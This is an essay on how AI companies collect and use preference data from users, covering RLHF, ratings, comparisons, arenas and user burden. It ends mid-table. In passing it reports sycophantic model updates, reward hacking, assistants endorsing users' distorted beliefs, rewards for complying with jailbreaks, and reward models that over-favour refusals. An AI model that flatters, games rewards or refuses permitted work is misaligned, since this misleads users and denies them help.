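# Collecting human preference data from deployed AI systems: exploration, user burden and ethics

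## What assistants collect from their users and what it is for

Companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini collect data from their users, including preference data, which records which model responses people favour. The companies use it to train or evaluate models. The most visible way they collect it is by showing a user two answers to a question during a conversation and asking which is better. One ChatGPT user copied the wording of this request into *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, a complaint on OpenAI's community forum. The request begins "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT" and includes the question "Which response do you prefer?"

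OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) contains a pair of answers that users could easily be asked to choose between, although OpenAI published them to present a new model. The question comes from someone in San Francisco who wants to cycle from the Mission district to Ocean Beach after work without getting soaked. The answer from the older model, GPT-5.5 Instant, is a bulleted forecast of rain, wind and temperature, with notes on coastal mist and dangerous surf. The answer from the newer GPT-5.6 Sol is that the rider would probably stay dry, that the headwind is the bigger factor, and that a light layer would help. OpenAI calls the shorter answer stronger. A cyclist who planned to go into the water might prefer the longer one, since only it mentions rip currents.

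A user's click is one bit of information, but companies collect much more with it. Google's *Feedback*, the policy for its AI Studio site, lists the conversation history, any uploaded files, the responses offered, the vote, the model and its settings. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that the company also collects the whole conversation when a user gives feedback.

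### From clicks to a trained model

The usual way to turn these records into a better model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error against a numerical reward, and an engineer usually has to write the rule that sets the reward. Nobody can write such a rule for a good answer about cycling to the beach, so RLHF bases the objective on people's judgements instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method's modern form to two groups that independently proposed learning from preferences in 2011. OpenAI later applied the method to language models. Its *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) reported better summaries than those of models ten times larger that had learned only from examples. By January 2022, OpenAI had made models trained with human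 feedback the default for developers, as it announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions*.

The procedure starts by collecting people's choices between two responses to a prompt. A single choice provides little information, but Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) note in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* that RLHF greatly improves a language model after only tens of thousands of interactions.

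The company then fits a reward model, a separate model that learns from the choices to predict how much people will like a response. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. People supplied picks and no scores, so the training needs a formula that connects the two. The Bradley–Terry model does this by turning the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that a person chooses one of them. If response A has score *r*<sub>A</sub> and response B has score *r*<sub>B</sub>, then

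$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.0, the probability that a person chooses A is *e*/(*e* + 1), or 2.718/3.718, which is about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2.0 gives about 88%.

Fitting adjusts the reward model so that the choices people made become probable under it. The penalty for each record is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the actual choice. If A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.0, the penalty is 0.31 for a vote for A and 1.31 for a vote for B, so the less expected vote changes the scores more. Dwaracherla and colleagues minimise the sum of these penalties, plus a term that keeps the model's parameters small.

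The formula discards some information that a user might care about. Only the gap between scores matters, so scores of −5 and −6 give the same 73% as 1 and 0, and a click between two terrible answers looks the same as a click between two good ones. In *Stupid Feature*, a forum user complains that ChatGPT had often offered two wrong answers and asked for a choice between them. A single score also can't distinguish a mild preference that everyone shares from a strong one held by three people in four.

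The last step is training the policy, which is the assistant's model regarded as a rule for producing responses to prompts. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A second term in the training objective usually keeps the policy close to the model it started from. Splitting the work this way means that people need to judge only a sample of responses. The reward model can then score as many more as the company wants to generate, and engineers can test it separately, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out. The split also makes reward hacking possible, where a model raises its measured reward in ways that do not serve the purpose of the measure.

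### Training, launching and exploring

Besides training on users' clicks, a company can count them to decide whether to launch a new version. It measures how often users picked the new version's answer over the old one's, which doesn't require fitting a reward model. Small differences take many votes to detect. If the true rate is 51%, a company needs roughly 10,000 votes before the lead over an even split reaches two standard errors.

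Companies also use evidence from users to make smaller product decisions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* reports that in January 2026 the company shortened the default thinking time of one ChatGPT model because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It cut the time again in February "based on testing".

The click can also tell a company about a response that it would not otherwise have shown. Exploration means showing a response that is not the system's best guess in order to learn from the reaction. Suppose the reward model favours the short cycling answer. A system that always shows its favourite will never find out that some cyclists want the surf warning. To find out, it has to show the long answer to somebody, and that person may well get a worse reply than the system could have given. (Researchers call the value users lose in this way regret.)

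Dwaracherla and colleagues describe drawing both responses at random from the same model as standard practice, and call it passive exploration. It turns up such surprises by luck. In active exploration, the system picks the pair to make the answer more informative. They found that active exploration reached the same quality with far fewer questions, although in their experiments a simulator chose between the responses and no person had to read them.

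One click can serve all of these purposes, but they call for different comparisons. Someone deciding on a launch wants an ordinary sample of what each version produces, while someone exploring may want the oddest pair of responses available.

### Side-by-side comparisons and A/B tests

The two-answer screen is a side-by-side comparison, in which one user sees two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. Users often call it an "A/B test". Two forum posts, *Give users an option to opt out of response selection* and *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, use the term this way. In an A/B test, however, the company gives different users different versions of the system and compares the groups. Each user sees one version, answers no question about it and need not know that a test is running.

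In a side-by-side comparison, the same person judges both responses to the same task, so differences between people or tasks can't explain the preference. But the user judges on a first reading, before acting on the answer. An A/B test has to average over thousands of people with unrelated tasks, which makes it noisier, but it can detect later effects, such as whether people keep using the assistant or complain more. The methods also burden users differently. A side-by-side comparison takes reading time from everyone who answers it. If the new version in an A/B test is worse, everyone in that group gets worse answers for as long as the test runs.

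The confusion is understandable, because companies combine the two. OpenAI counts preferences from side-by-side comparisons among the measures it reads during an A/B test.

### Why ask users when there are paid annotators

AI companies already pay annotators, people who judge responses for a living, and they go on paying them. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists both kinds of source. OpenAI states there that it may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, subject to their settings and opt-outs, and that vendors and experienced professionals create further data. ("Interactions" is a much wider category than preference data, and the summary gives no breakdown.)

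Unlike annotators, users have a task of their own. A cyclist asking an assistant for help knows whether the plan includes a swim, but an annotator rating the response has to guess.

Companies have partly closed this gap by handing users' conversations to annotators. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to rate and critique ChatGPT's replies to real prompts, and that Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, also uses human review. The contractors see no usernames, but Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, adds that they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the person. A company can therefore get judgments on real tasks without asking users for them, but those judgments lack the user's own knowledge of what they wanted. Contractors can also be instructed to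 correct problems that users are not well placed to correct, such as flattery they have just received. According to Cox, internal documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, meaning less likely to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

Another advantage of asking users is scale. OpenAI said in August 2026 that ChatGPT had 1 billion weekly users. If one in a thousand of them answered a single comparison, the company would collect a million choices a week, enough to learn about rare subjects and less common languages that a team of annotators would barely cover. Tahaei (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a study carried out with the marketplace eBay, argues more generally that user feedback can be cheap, scalable and representative. I think "representative" is the weakest of these claims, because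 users choose whether to answer. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, argue that the design of ChatGPT's feedback features amplifies some perspectives and marginalises others.

The more technical attraction of user feedback is that it provides on-policy data, which is feedback on responses produced by the same version of the model that is being trained. A reward model learns from responses people have judged. As training changes the policy, its responses become unlike those, and the reward model has to extrapolate to score them. New judgements of the current policy's responses correct this. Annotators can provide these too, but a deployed assistant produces new responses all day for users who are already reading them, so the supply is continuous.

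### How OpenAI updates ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the whole training sequence. The company wrote it after withdrawing an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter people. OpenAI starts with a base model that has already learned from a large body of text, fine-tunes it on ideal responses written by people or existing models, and then runs reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once. These signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The weights on the signals shape the result. For the withdrawn update, OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down.

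Even a minor signal can have wide effects. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing use of goblin metaphors to a reward meant for one optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward favoured outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin", and the habit spread to answers where the personality was switched off. User votes did not cause this, but OpenAI warns that such a habit can spread further when developers reuse the model's outputs in preference data.

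OpenAI puts a finished candidate model through automated evaluations, hands-on testing by staff and safety checks. If the model looks promising, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. User feedback is therefore part of both the model's training and its later testing, so a fault that users happen to like can get through both.

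OpenAI has since added a step before release, described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). To preview how a candidate model may behave in realistic conversations, the company takes de-identified conversations from an earlier deployment, keeps the opening of each and has the candidate write the next response. No user has to read a bad answer in the process. The simulation can show what a model would do, but learning whether people like the result still requires feedback from people, and OpenAI presents the method as a complement to its other checks. The cycle starts again after release, and OpenAI described a March 2026 update to ChatGPT's tone and conversational flow as directly reflecting user feedback.

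Collecting preference data from a deployed assistant depends on people who opened it for some other reason. A contractor is paid to read two answers carefully, but for a cyclist who wants to know whether to take a jacket, the second answer is extra reading. Tahaei found that the industry's current tools commonly give too little attention to what users get out of giving feedback. In *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, a user who wants to help improve ChatGPT and has sent in plenty of feedback objects that the comparisons break momentum in the middle of detailed work. In *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, another user refuses to test for free and deletes the chat whenever the two answers appear.

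## Choosing a signal: ratings, comparisons or behaviour

A user who refuses to choose between two answers may still give the company useful feedback. Suppose the San Francisco cyclist gets the short answer about wind and a light layer. They might tap the thumbs up, or ask "is it safe to swim?", which shows that the answer left something out. If they close the app and go for a ride, the company learns almost nothing.

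The main signals differ in what they reveal and in what they ask of the user:

| Signal | What it reveals | How often it occurs | Who gives it | How it misleads | What it asks of the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs and hearts | Whether one response pleased or annoyed someone | Rarely | Mostly people with strong reactions | Favours warmth and agreement; omits the reason | One tap |
| Side-by-side comparison | Which of two responses someone prefers, but not whether either is good | As often as the company asks and users answer | People willing to answer the question | Length, formatting and speed can sway the choice | Reading a second response |
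| Follow-up message | Often what was wrong, and sometimes how to fix it | Fairly often, mostly as complaints | People who carry on after a poor response | Mixes real faults with personal wishes and unfair complaints | Nothing extra |
| Kept, edited or discarded work | Whether the response was usable | Whenever the product can observe the work | Users of coding and writing tools | People keep errors they haven't noticed | No time, but some privacy |

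### Thumbs and hearts

Users can give a thumb or a heart with one tap, but they rarely do. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's assistant receive a heart. Meta trained a reward model on 100,000 of these hearts. At that rate, collecting them takes about 100 million messages. An assistant with a billion users would send that many if one user in ten received a single message, but a start-up whose assistant sends 10,000 messages a day would need about 27 years.

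Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful enough, easy to read as positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. To test the link with satisfaction, they checked whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. When the share of first-day responses that a user hearted was ten percentage points higher (one extra heart per ten responses), the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for how much people used the assistant on the first day, but an enthusiastic newcomer may both give more hearts and stay, so the correlation doesn't show that better responses made people stay.

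Hearts at Meta also cluster in conversations involving companionship, recommendations or personal writing, and people often use one to say goodbye. A company that wants to know whether its assistant answers tax questions correctly would learn little from hearts.

A thumbs down has a different weakness in that it omits the reason. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured how much the reason helps a model correct an answer. They had a model plant errors in good answers to hard technical prompts, for instance by swapping a cause and its effect, and then asked a model to improve the answers. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, repaired 49% of them without feedback. It repaired 60% when told only that there was a problem, which corresponds to a thumbs down. It repaired 66% when given a description of the problem and 81% when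 given an explanation of how to fix it. A model wrote this feedback, so it was probably clearer than most real complaints.

### People who rate are not a random sample

People who find an answer merely adequate seldom rate it. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes most raters as either delighted or disappointed, with disappointment far more common. Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 answers and 80% of them satisfy the user. If one in 1,000 satisfied users taps thumbs up and one in 100 dissatisfied users taps thumbs down, the company receives 80 thumbs up and 200 thumbs down, so only 29% of its ratings are positive.

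In general, if a share *q* of answers satisfies users, and dissatisfied users are *k* times as likely to rate, then

$$\text{positive share of ratings} = \frac{q}{q + k(1-q)}$$

In the example, *q* is 0.8 and *k* is 10. But an assistant that satisfied only 29% of its users, all equally likely to rate, would get the same result. Collecting more ratings doesn't help distinguish these cases. The company has to learn *k* some other way, for example by asking a random sample of users, which means interrupting people who would otherwise stay silent.

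Morandi and Viswanathan used a simulation to test a statistical correction for biased ratings. They took a public dataset of responses, treated GPT-4's scores as the true quality and generated biased ratings from them. The plain average of these ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their method groups conversations by topic, estimates quality within each topic and weights the topics by how common they are. With rough prior knowledge of how often people rate, its estimates were off by 4 to 13 points. Without that knowledge, every version they tried was off by 22 to 33 points. The correction depends on how well the operator understands the people who don't rate, and the study did not test it on live users.

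Biased ratings can still be used to rank two versions of an assistant. If dissatisfied users remain 10 times as likely to rate as satisfied ones (*k* = 10), and a new version satisfies 85% of users instead of 80%, the positive share of ratings rises from 29% to 36%. The comparison fails if the new version changes who rates. A warmer, more talkative model might prompt more satisfied users to leave a rating without answering any question better.

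Even if everyone rated, the company would learn only what people approved of at the time. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In some, the assistant confirmed a user's story of persecution or scripted a user's romantic messages word for word. Severe cases were rare, but in Claude's user feedback data, conversations flagged as moderate or severe had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline. Some users regretted sending messages that the assistant had drafted, but a thumbs up given before the regret would still count in the assistant's favour.

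### Feedback in the next message

Users who never rate responses will still write corrections such as "no, I meant the other file", and using these messages as feedback requires no extra effort from them. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs. A language model classified each follow-up message by the user's attitude to the previous response. About 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Most of the neutral messages were new requests.

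How scarce feedback looks depends on how it is defined. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) annotated 34 WildChat conversations by hand. Their definition of feedback included rephrased requests and requests for missing details, and 30 of the 34 second messages contained some. Language models have trouble applying this definition, however. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback that Liu and colleagues had marked in the conversations they annotated in full.

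Some dissatisfaction barely shows in users' messages. In *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026), users themselves reported being dissatisfied in 17.8% of cases. The best detector that read only their messages scored about 33% on a measure where random guessing gets 17.8% and perfect detection gets 100%.

Turning messages into training data takes several steps. An early method was WildFeedback, which Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, applied to 148,715 WildChat conversations:

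1. GPT-4 checks each user message against nine descriptions of satisfaction, such as thanks or praise, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as asking for a revision or pointing out an error. About 12.8% of the conversations contained a match.
2. GPT-4 summarises what the user wanted, for instance short and direct answers.
3. The response that drew the complaint becomes the rejected half of a preference pair, and the conversation leading up to it becomes the prompt.
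4. GPT-4 writes a new response that follows the summary, with an added instruction to be safe. This becomes the preferred half.

In another version, the model being trained writes both responses, and GPT-4 discards pairs in which the new response doesn't suit the user's preferences better than the other. This produced 20,281 preference samples.

No user saw the preferred responses, so each pair is partly a guess about what would have satisfied someone. Much of the gain also came from GPT-4. Training on the four-step version raised the win rate of Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, from 15.4% to 32.4% on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult technical requests. But training on responses that GPT-4 had both written and judged, with no user feedback, raised it to 30.5%. Users' complaints helped more clearly on a test built from other users' complaints, where LLaMA 3 trained on WildFeedback beat LLaMA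 3 trained without user feedback in 45.5% of comparisons and lost in 38.8%.

WildReward does not use the invented responses. Peng and colleagues had a language model rate each follow-up message on a five-level scale, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and default to neutral when the evidence was weak. They reclassified about 12,310 neutral cases as positive because the user had praised a neighbouring response on a similar subject. After discarding the remaining neutral cases, they had 186,000 responses with labels from 1 to 4.

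For each response, their reward model estimates the probabilities that its label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The response's score is one plus the sum of these probabilities, so 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give 2.6. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this score has a fixed scale, so it can distinguish a pair of terrible answers from a pair of good ones.

The follow-up messages also contain unfair complaints. When an assistant correctly refuses a harmful request, the user may object, and a naive pipeline would record the refusal as a bad response. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such labels, about 0.3% of the dataset. The correction raised the share of test cases in which their smaller reward model preferred a proper refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. But on harmless requests, where the model should prefer the helpful answer, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 72.0% because the corrected model favoured refusals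 too often. At Meta, Han and colleagues also found that the reward model trained on hearts sometimes gave valid refusals low scores.

Peng and colleagues compared datasets of equal size and found that data from ten times as many users consistently produced better reward models. This supports collecting data from ordinary users as well as from a small team of annotators.

### Whether these complaints improve a model

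Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint makes better training data than the mere fact that someone complained. They took conversations in which users had complained from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. GPT-4o-mini wrote replacement responses. In one condition it was given the complaint, and in the other it answered the original request without it. The researchers then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the replacements.

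Training on the complaints improved scores on short questions but lowered them on harder ones. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, Vicuna trained on WildChat scored 6.86 with the complaints and 6.38 without them. On WildBench, which contains longer and more complex requests from real users, the complaints lowered its score from 28.0 to 23.4, below the 26.0 it had scored before any of this training. Across both models and both collections, the complaints raised the score in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench and lowered it in all four on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already spell out what they want in WildBench requests, and that training on complaints may teach a model to guess at unspoken wishes instead of following instructions.

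Praise was a flawed signal too. In the Chatbot Arena data, many of the requests that led to praise came from people trying to get a model to produce something it should refuse (jailbreaking), and they praised it when it did. A company that simply trained its model to repeat whatever users praised would be rewarding it for complying with jailbreaks.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that automatic evaluations hide how useful complaints are. They took 1,000 real complaints and had models revise the responses with and without the complaint. Including the complaint raised the share of revisions that fixed the problem from 70% to 89% for a large model, and from 26% to 53% for a small one. When only the revision written with the complaint fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred it in just 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. Liu and colleagues also relied on automatic judges,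 so they may have missed real improvements.

That is a good reason to be cautious about the WildBench scores, but it doesn't show that training on complaints works. The grader checked whether each revision addressed the complaint, and only one revision came from a model that had been shown the complaint, so that revision was almost guaranteed some advantage. The grader also agreed poorly with a human annotator on the real conversations. The experiment revised individual responses without training a model.

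A complaint can help fix one person's answer without being useful for anyone else's. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The assistant should change that recipe, but it shouldn't learn to give everyone vegan pasta. The researchers used a model as a filter, and it classified only 47.9% of complaints as applicable to all users asking the same question.

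### What people do with the response

Some products can record what users do with a response. A coding tool such as Cursor can record whether a programmer keeps a suggested change, and a writing tool can record how someone edits a draft. An edit is especially informative because it provides a preference pair, the draft and the version the user wanted, without anyone having to ask the user a question. Researchers have used edits to infer preferences, but Liu and colleagues note that most such methods work only in particular kinds of application.

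Whether a user keeps a response is weaker evidence of what they prefer than it looks. A programmer may keep code because they haven't found the bug in it, or delete good code because the plan changed. Many conversations also produce nothing to keep. If a cyclist asks whether to take a jacket on a ride, for example, the assistant has no record of whether they took it.

Companies can fall back on how long people stay and whether they return, but these measures are hard to interpret. *BoRP* (2026) points out that a long session can mean immersion or confusion, and that data on returning users arrives too late to guide rapid changes. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers and used webcams to track where they looked. Adding this information raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. This required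 no extra clicks from the workers, but many users would surely rather answer a question than let an assistant track their eyes.

### Sites that people visit to compare models

Comparison sites, often called arenas, collect side-by-side choices without interrupting anyone's task, because people visit them to compare AI systems. The French government runs one, compar:IA, which it opened in October 2024 to collect preference data in French.

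*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where visitors compare two unnamed models. Visitors don't need an account. They tick a box consenting to reuse of the data, then type any prompt. The two models respond side by side, and visitors can continue the conversation with both. They can react to single messages or vote for the conversation they prefer. The site then reveals the models' names and estimates the environmental impact of the responses.

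By 7 February 2026 the site had recorded over 300,000 unique visitors, 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes. That is about four votes for every ten prompts, a higher rate than any assistant could expect from hearts. About 89% of the prompts were in French, compared with a reported 1.5% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, so the site fills a gap for anyone training a model for French speakers.

The people and prompts differ from those of an ordinary assistant, though. Visitors choose to take part and tend to be interested in AI or digital tools already. Schools and universities use the site heavily, and science, technology and education account for about 32% of the topics. The government may publish any prompt, so people are reluctant to enter confidential work, and few prompts concern law, healthcare or internal administration. The site's French identity may also lead people to ask more about French culture than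 they normally would. The site doesn't record age or occupation, so researchers can't reweight the votes to match the wider population.

Visitors may also behave like testers. Termignon and colleagues warn that people on such sites may write short prompts to try out a model instead of getting something done. Liu and colleagues saw the same contrast between their datasets. The Chatbot Arena conversations were shorter, with more edge cases and ill-defined tasks, while WildChat was closer to everyday needs. Like paid annotators, visitors with no use for the answer have to guess whether it would have been useful. They may vote for the longer or more confident response, or the one with more emojis, without reading both carefully. (Copilot Arena avoids part of this problem by putting comparisons inside a code editor, where programmers have work of their own.)

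### Matching the signal to the task

Thumbs ratings can help a company decide whether to launch a new version, because it can compare their rates between the groups in an A/B test, where much of the bias from who chooses to rate cancels out. The company should also check whether people rate more often under the new version, which would suggest that the raters in the two groups differ. Side-by-side comparisons suit differences that users can see at a glance, such as tone or layout. They also work for rare languages, where a public arena can collect votes that a company's own traffic wouldn't supply.

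A company should start with follow-up messages to find out what is going wrong, because users often say in them what the fault is. Someone still has to separate general faults from personal wishes before the company trains on these messages. For code and documents, the company can look at what users keep and edit, so that it counts a response as a success only after the user has tried to use it.

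None of these signals helps much when the user can't recognise an error. Someone who receives a confident but wrong answer about their taxes may rate it highly, prefer it to a correct but hesitant one and copy it into their return. For questions like that, the company needs experts or automatic checks.

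## What a comparison costs the user, and how to ask for less

Suppose ChatGPT gives the San Francisco cyclist two answers and asks which is better. The cyclist has to wait for the slower answer to finish, read an extra reply, and decide between the two. If only one answer recommends a jacket, they also have to work out which to believe. By the time they have voted, they may have forgotten what they were going to ask next. The company pays only for generating the extra answer, so it can easily overlook the user's time and effort.

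Companies that run chat assistants don't appear to have published measurements of the burden that comparisons place on users, although they could presumably record how long users spend on the two-answer screen and how many leave without voting. Outside researchers have timed comparisons made by other groups, including annotators, people with paralysis and programmers.

### How long comparisons take

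Comparing long answers carefully is slow. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) timed annotators as they compared pairs of long answers to deliberately difficult questions about a document, such as a news story or a Wikipedia page. Annotators took 419 seconds on average, or about seven minutes, to pick the better answer. When they also had to highlight passages they liked or disliked and tick reasons, they took 455 seconds, only 9% longer, so they apparently spent most of the time reading and judging. They still often disagreed about which answer was better, with an agreement score of 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

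An ordinary user wouldn't spend seven minutes on this. The annotators had to be thorough and had a source document to consult, while the cyclist can stop reading as soon as one answer looks good enough. The seven-minute figure is more useful as a check on users' votes, because someone who chooses between two long answers after ten seconds has not compared them as the annotators did.

Repeated comparisons also wear people out. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with partial or complete paralysis to watch videos of a kitchen robot and say how it should behave, for instance how fast it should move and how close it should come. Covering every pair of settings would have taken 153 comparisons, but the researchers stopped after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. By then participants had completed about 41, or one every 44 seconds, and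 were badly fatigued.

The same people could express their preferences in 4 minutes 10 seconds with a questionnaire, or in 6 minutes 16 seconds with spoken or written comments. They rated commenting as less demanding than comparing on every measure of workload. One participant who had to comment right after the comparisons was still so tired that commenting seemed hard too.

These numbers don't transfer directly to a chatbot, because the participants had severe motor impairments and hardly anyone using ChatGPT answers 41 comparisons in a row. But assistants have disabled users too, and a second response takes more effort for some people than for others. Someone who listens to responses through a screen reader, for example, can't glance over two of them.

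One experiment found no significant increase in workload when people read ten responses instead of one. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust, Reliability, and Anthropomorphization*, recruited 19 people at their university. Each participant saw one GPT-4 answer to a question in one condition, ten answers in another, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted in matching colours in a third. They had up to two minutes to inspect the single answer and up to four to inspect the ten unhighlighted ones. After each condition, they rated their workload on a standard questionnaire.

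The researchers argue that reading ten answers must be more work than reading one for anyone who engages with them all, and suggest that participants may not have read them thoroughly. The sample was also small, and many of the answers were similar. Participants first answered the question themselves and then worked on the same one throughout, which probably made the later conditions easier. Ordinary users would probably skim too, which would keep the burden low but make their votes less informative.

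Some participants in this experiment saw GPT-4 give different answers on different tries to a logic puzzle about which of three women has an elder brother. One said in an interview that they were inclined to trust a single answer because they had nothing better to go on, but concluded from the conflicting ones that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". That doubt was useful because many of the answers were wrong. But a participant who got the same main answer every time to a question about Jupiter's density said they wouldn't even check Google.

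A second answer can protect a user from a confident mistake, but the user still has to find the right answer. Someone who replied to *Stupid Feature* had asked ChatGPT to choose between options because they were indecisive, and it gave two responses with different choices. The user had to reload the page and generate a new response, and once hit the hourly message limit as a result.

None of these researchers interrupted people who were doing their own work, so the evidence about losing one's train of thought is mostly anecdotal. *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data* reports that another comparison appeared while its author was writing the complaint.

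### Copilot Arena

The closest thing to a direct measurement of the burden on users comes from programmers doing their own work. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code that suggests code completions as someone types. Most tools of this kind show one suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. This extension shows two from different models, one above the other. Tab accepts the top suggestion and Shift+Tab accepts the bottom one. Programmers who like neither can keep typing.

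Accepting a suggestion counts as a vote for the model that wrote it. Programmers would have pressed a key to accept a suggestion anyway, so voting takes almost no extra effort, but they still have to wait for the second suggestion and read it.

Over three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes, or about seven each. Their only compensation was free use of ten leading models. The extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions in that time, so it collected roughly one vote for every 390. Suggestions appear automatically, and people probably type past many of them without reading, so the lack of a vote doesn't mean that a programmer disliked the suggestion.

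The extension shows nothing until both suggestions are ready. If it showed the faster one first, programmers might accept it before seeing the other, and the votes would partly measure speed. But showing both together means programmers always have to wait for the slower model. If each model takes more than two seconds on 10% of requests, and their delays are independent, programmers wait more than two seconds on 19% of requests.

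Chi and colleagues found that the longer the wait, the less likely programmers were to accept either suggestion. A slow comparison therefore costs the programmer more time and yields fewer votes. The researchers reduced the wait by changing how often each pair of models appears:

1. They use past records to estimate how long the slower model in each pair tends to take, allowing for occasional very long delays.
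2. They give each pair of models *i* and *j* an adjustable number, θ<sub>ij</sub>, which determines how often the pair appears.
3. They adjust these numbers to shorten the expected wait, which makes fast pairs more common.

The probability of showing a pair is

$$P(i,j)=\frac{e^{\theta_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k<l}e^{\theta_{kl}/\tau}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all pairs of models. The constant τ keeps the rule from showing only the fastest pair. If one pair has a θ of 5 and another a θ of 0, the first appears 2.7 times as often when τ is 5, but only 1.6 times as often when τ is 10. The researchers used values of τ between 5 and 10.

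This rule cut the median wait by 33%, from 1.61 seconds when all pairs were shown equally often to 1.07 seconds. Slow models take part in fewer comparisons, so their rankings are less certain, though every model still received at least 2,000 votes.

The extension also saves the programmer effort in smaller ways. It shows a single suggestion when the two are identical or when one model returns nothing. It stores suggestions and reuses them when the programmer types something that matches.

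This may work less well for a chatbot. The median vote came seven seconds after the suggestions appeared, but code suggestions are short, with a default limit of 20 lines, and a programmer can often see quickly whether one fits. Comparing two answers of several paragraphs would take much longer. The users had also chosen to install a research tool that they knew would show them pairs. The finding most likely to carry over is that people stop voting when comparisons are slow.

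### How burden produces bad data

*A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, a forum post by an iPad user, describes how ChatGPT showed two answers in panes so narrow that they cut off the edges of the text. The user had to scroll sideways in both, and when short of time often skipped the question or picked an answer at random. *Stupid Feature* describes having to choose between two answers that were practically identical apart from a capital letter on the first word, and on other occasions between two that were wrong. Two undated forum posts can't show how common such problems are, and OpenAI may have changed the layout since. However, the effect of random clicks on the data is easy to calculate.

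Suppose users prefer a new model's answer in 52% of comparisons, and the company wants to distinguish this from an even split. It uses a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The number of comparisons it needs is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 0.25}{d^2}$$

Here *d* is the lead over 50%, which is 0.02. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and 80%, and 0.25 is the variance of a vote that splits almost evenly. The result is about 4,900 comparisons.

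Now suppose 30% of users click at random. Their votes split evenly, so the observed preference falls to 0.7 × 52% + 0.3 × 50%, or 51.4%, and the lead shrinks from 2 points to 1.4. Because *n* is inversely proportional to the square of the lead, the company needs about 10,000 comparisons. It has to interrupt users twice as often, which may lead more of them to click at random.

The damage is smaller if the same people skip the question instead:

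| Share of users who don't compare the answers | Observed preference if they click at random | Comparisons to show if they click at random | Comparisons to show if they skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52.0% | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| 10% | 51.8% | 6,000 | 5,400 |
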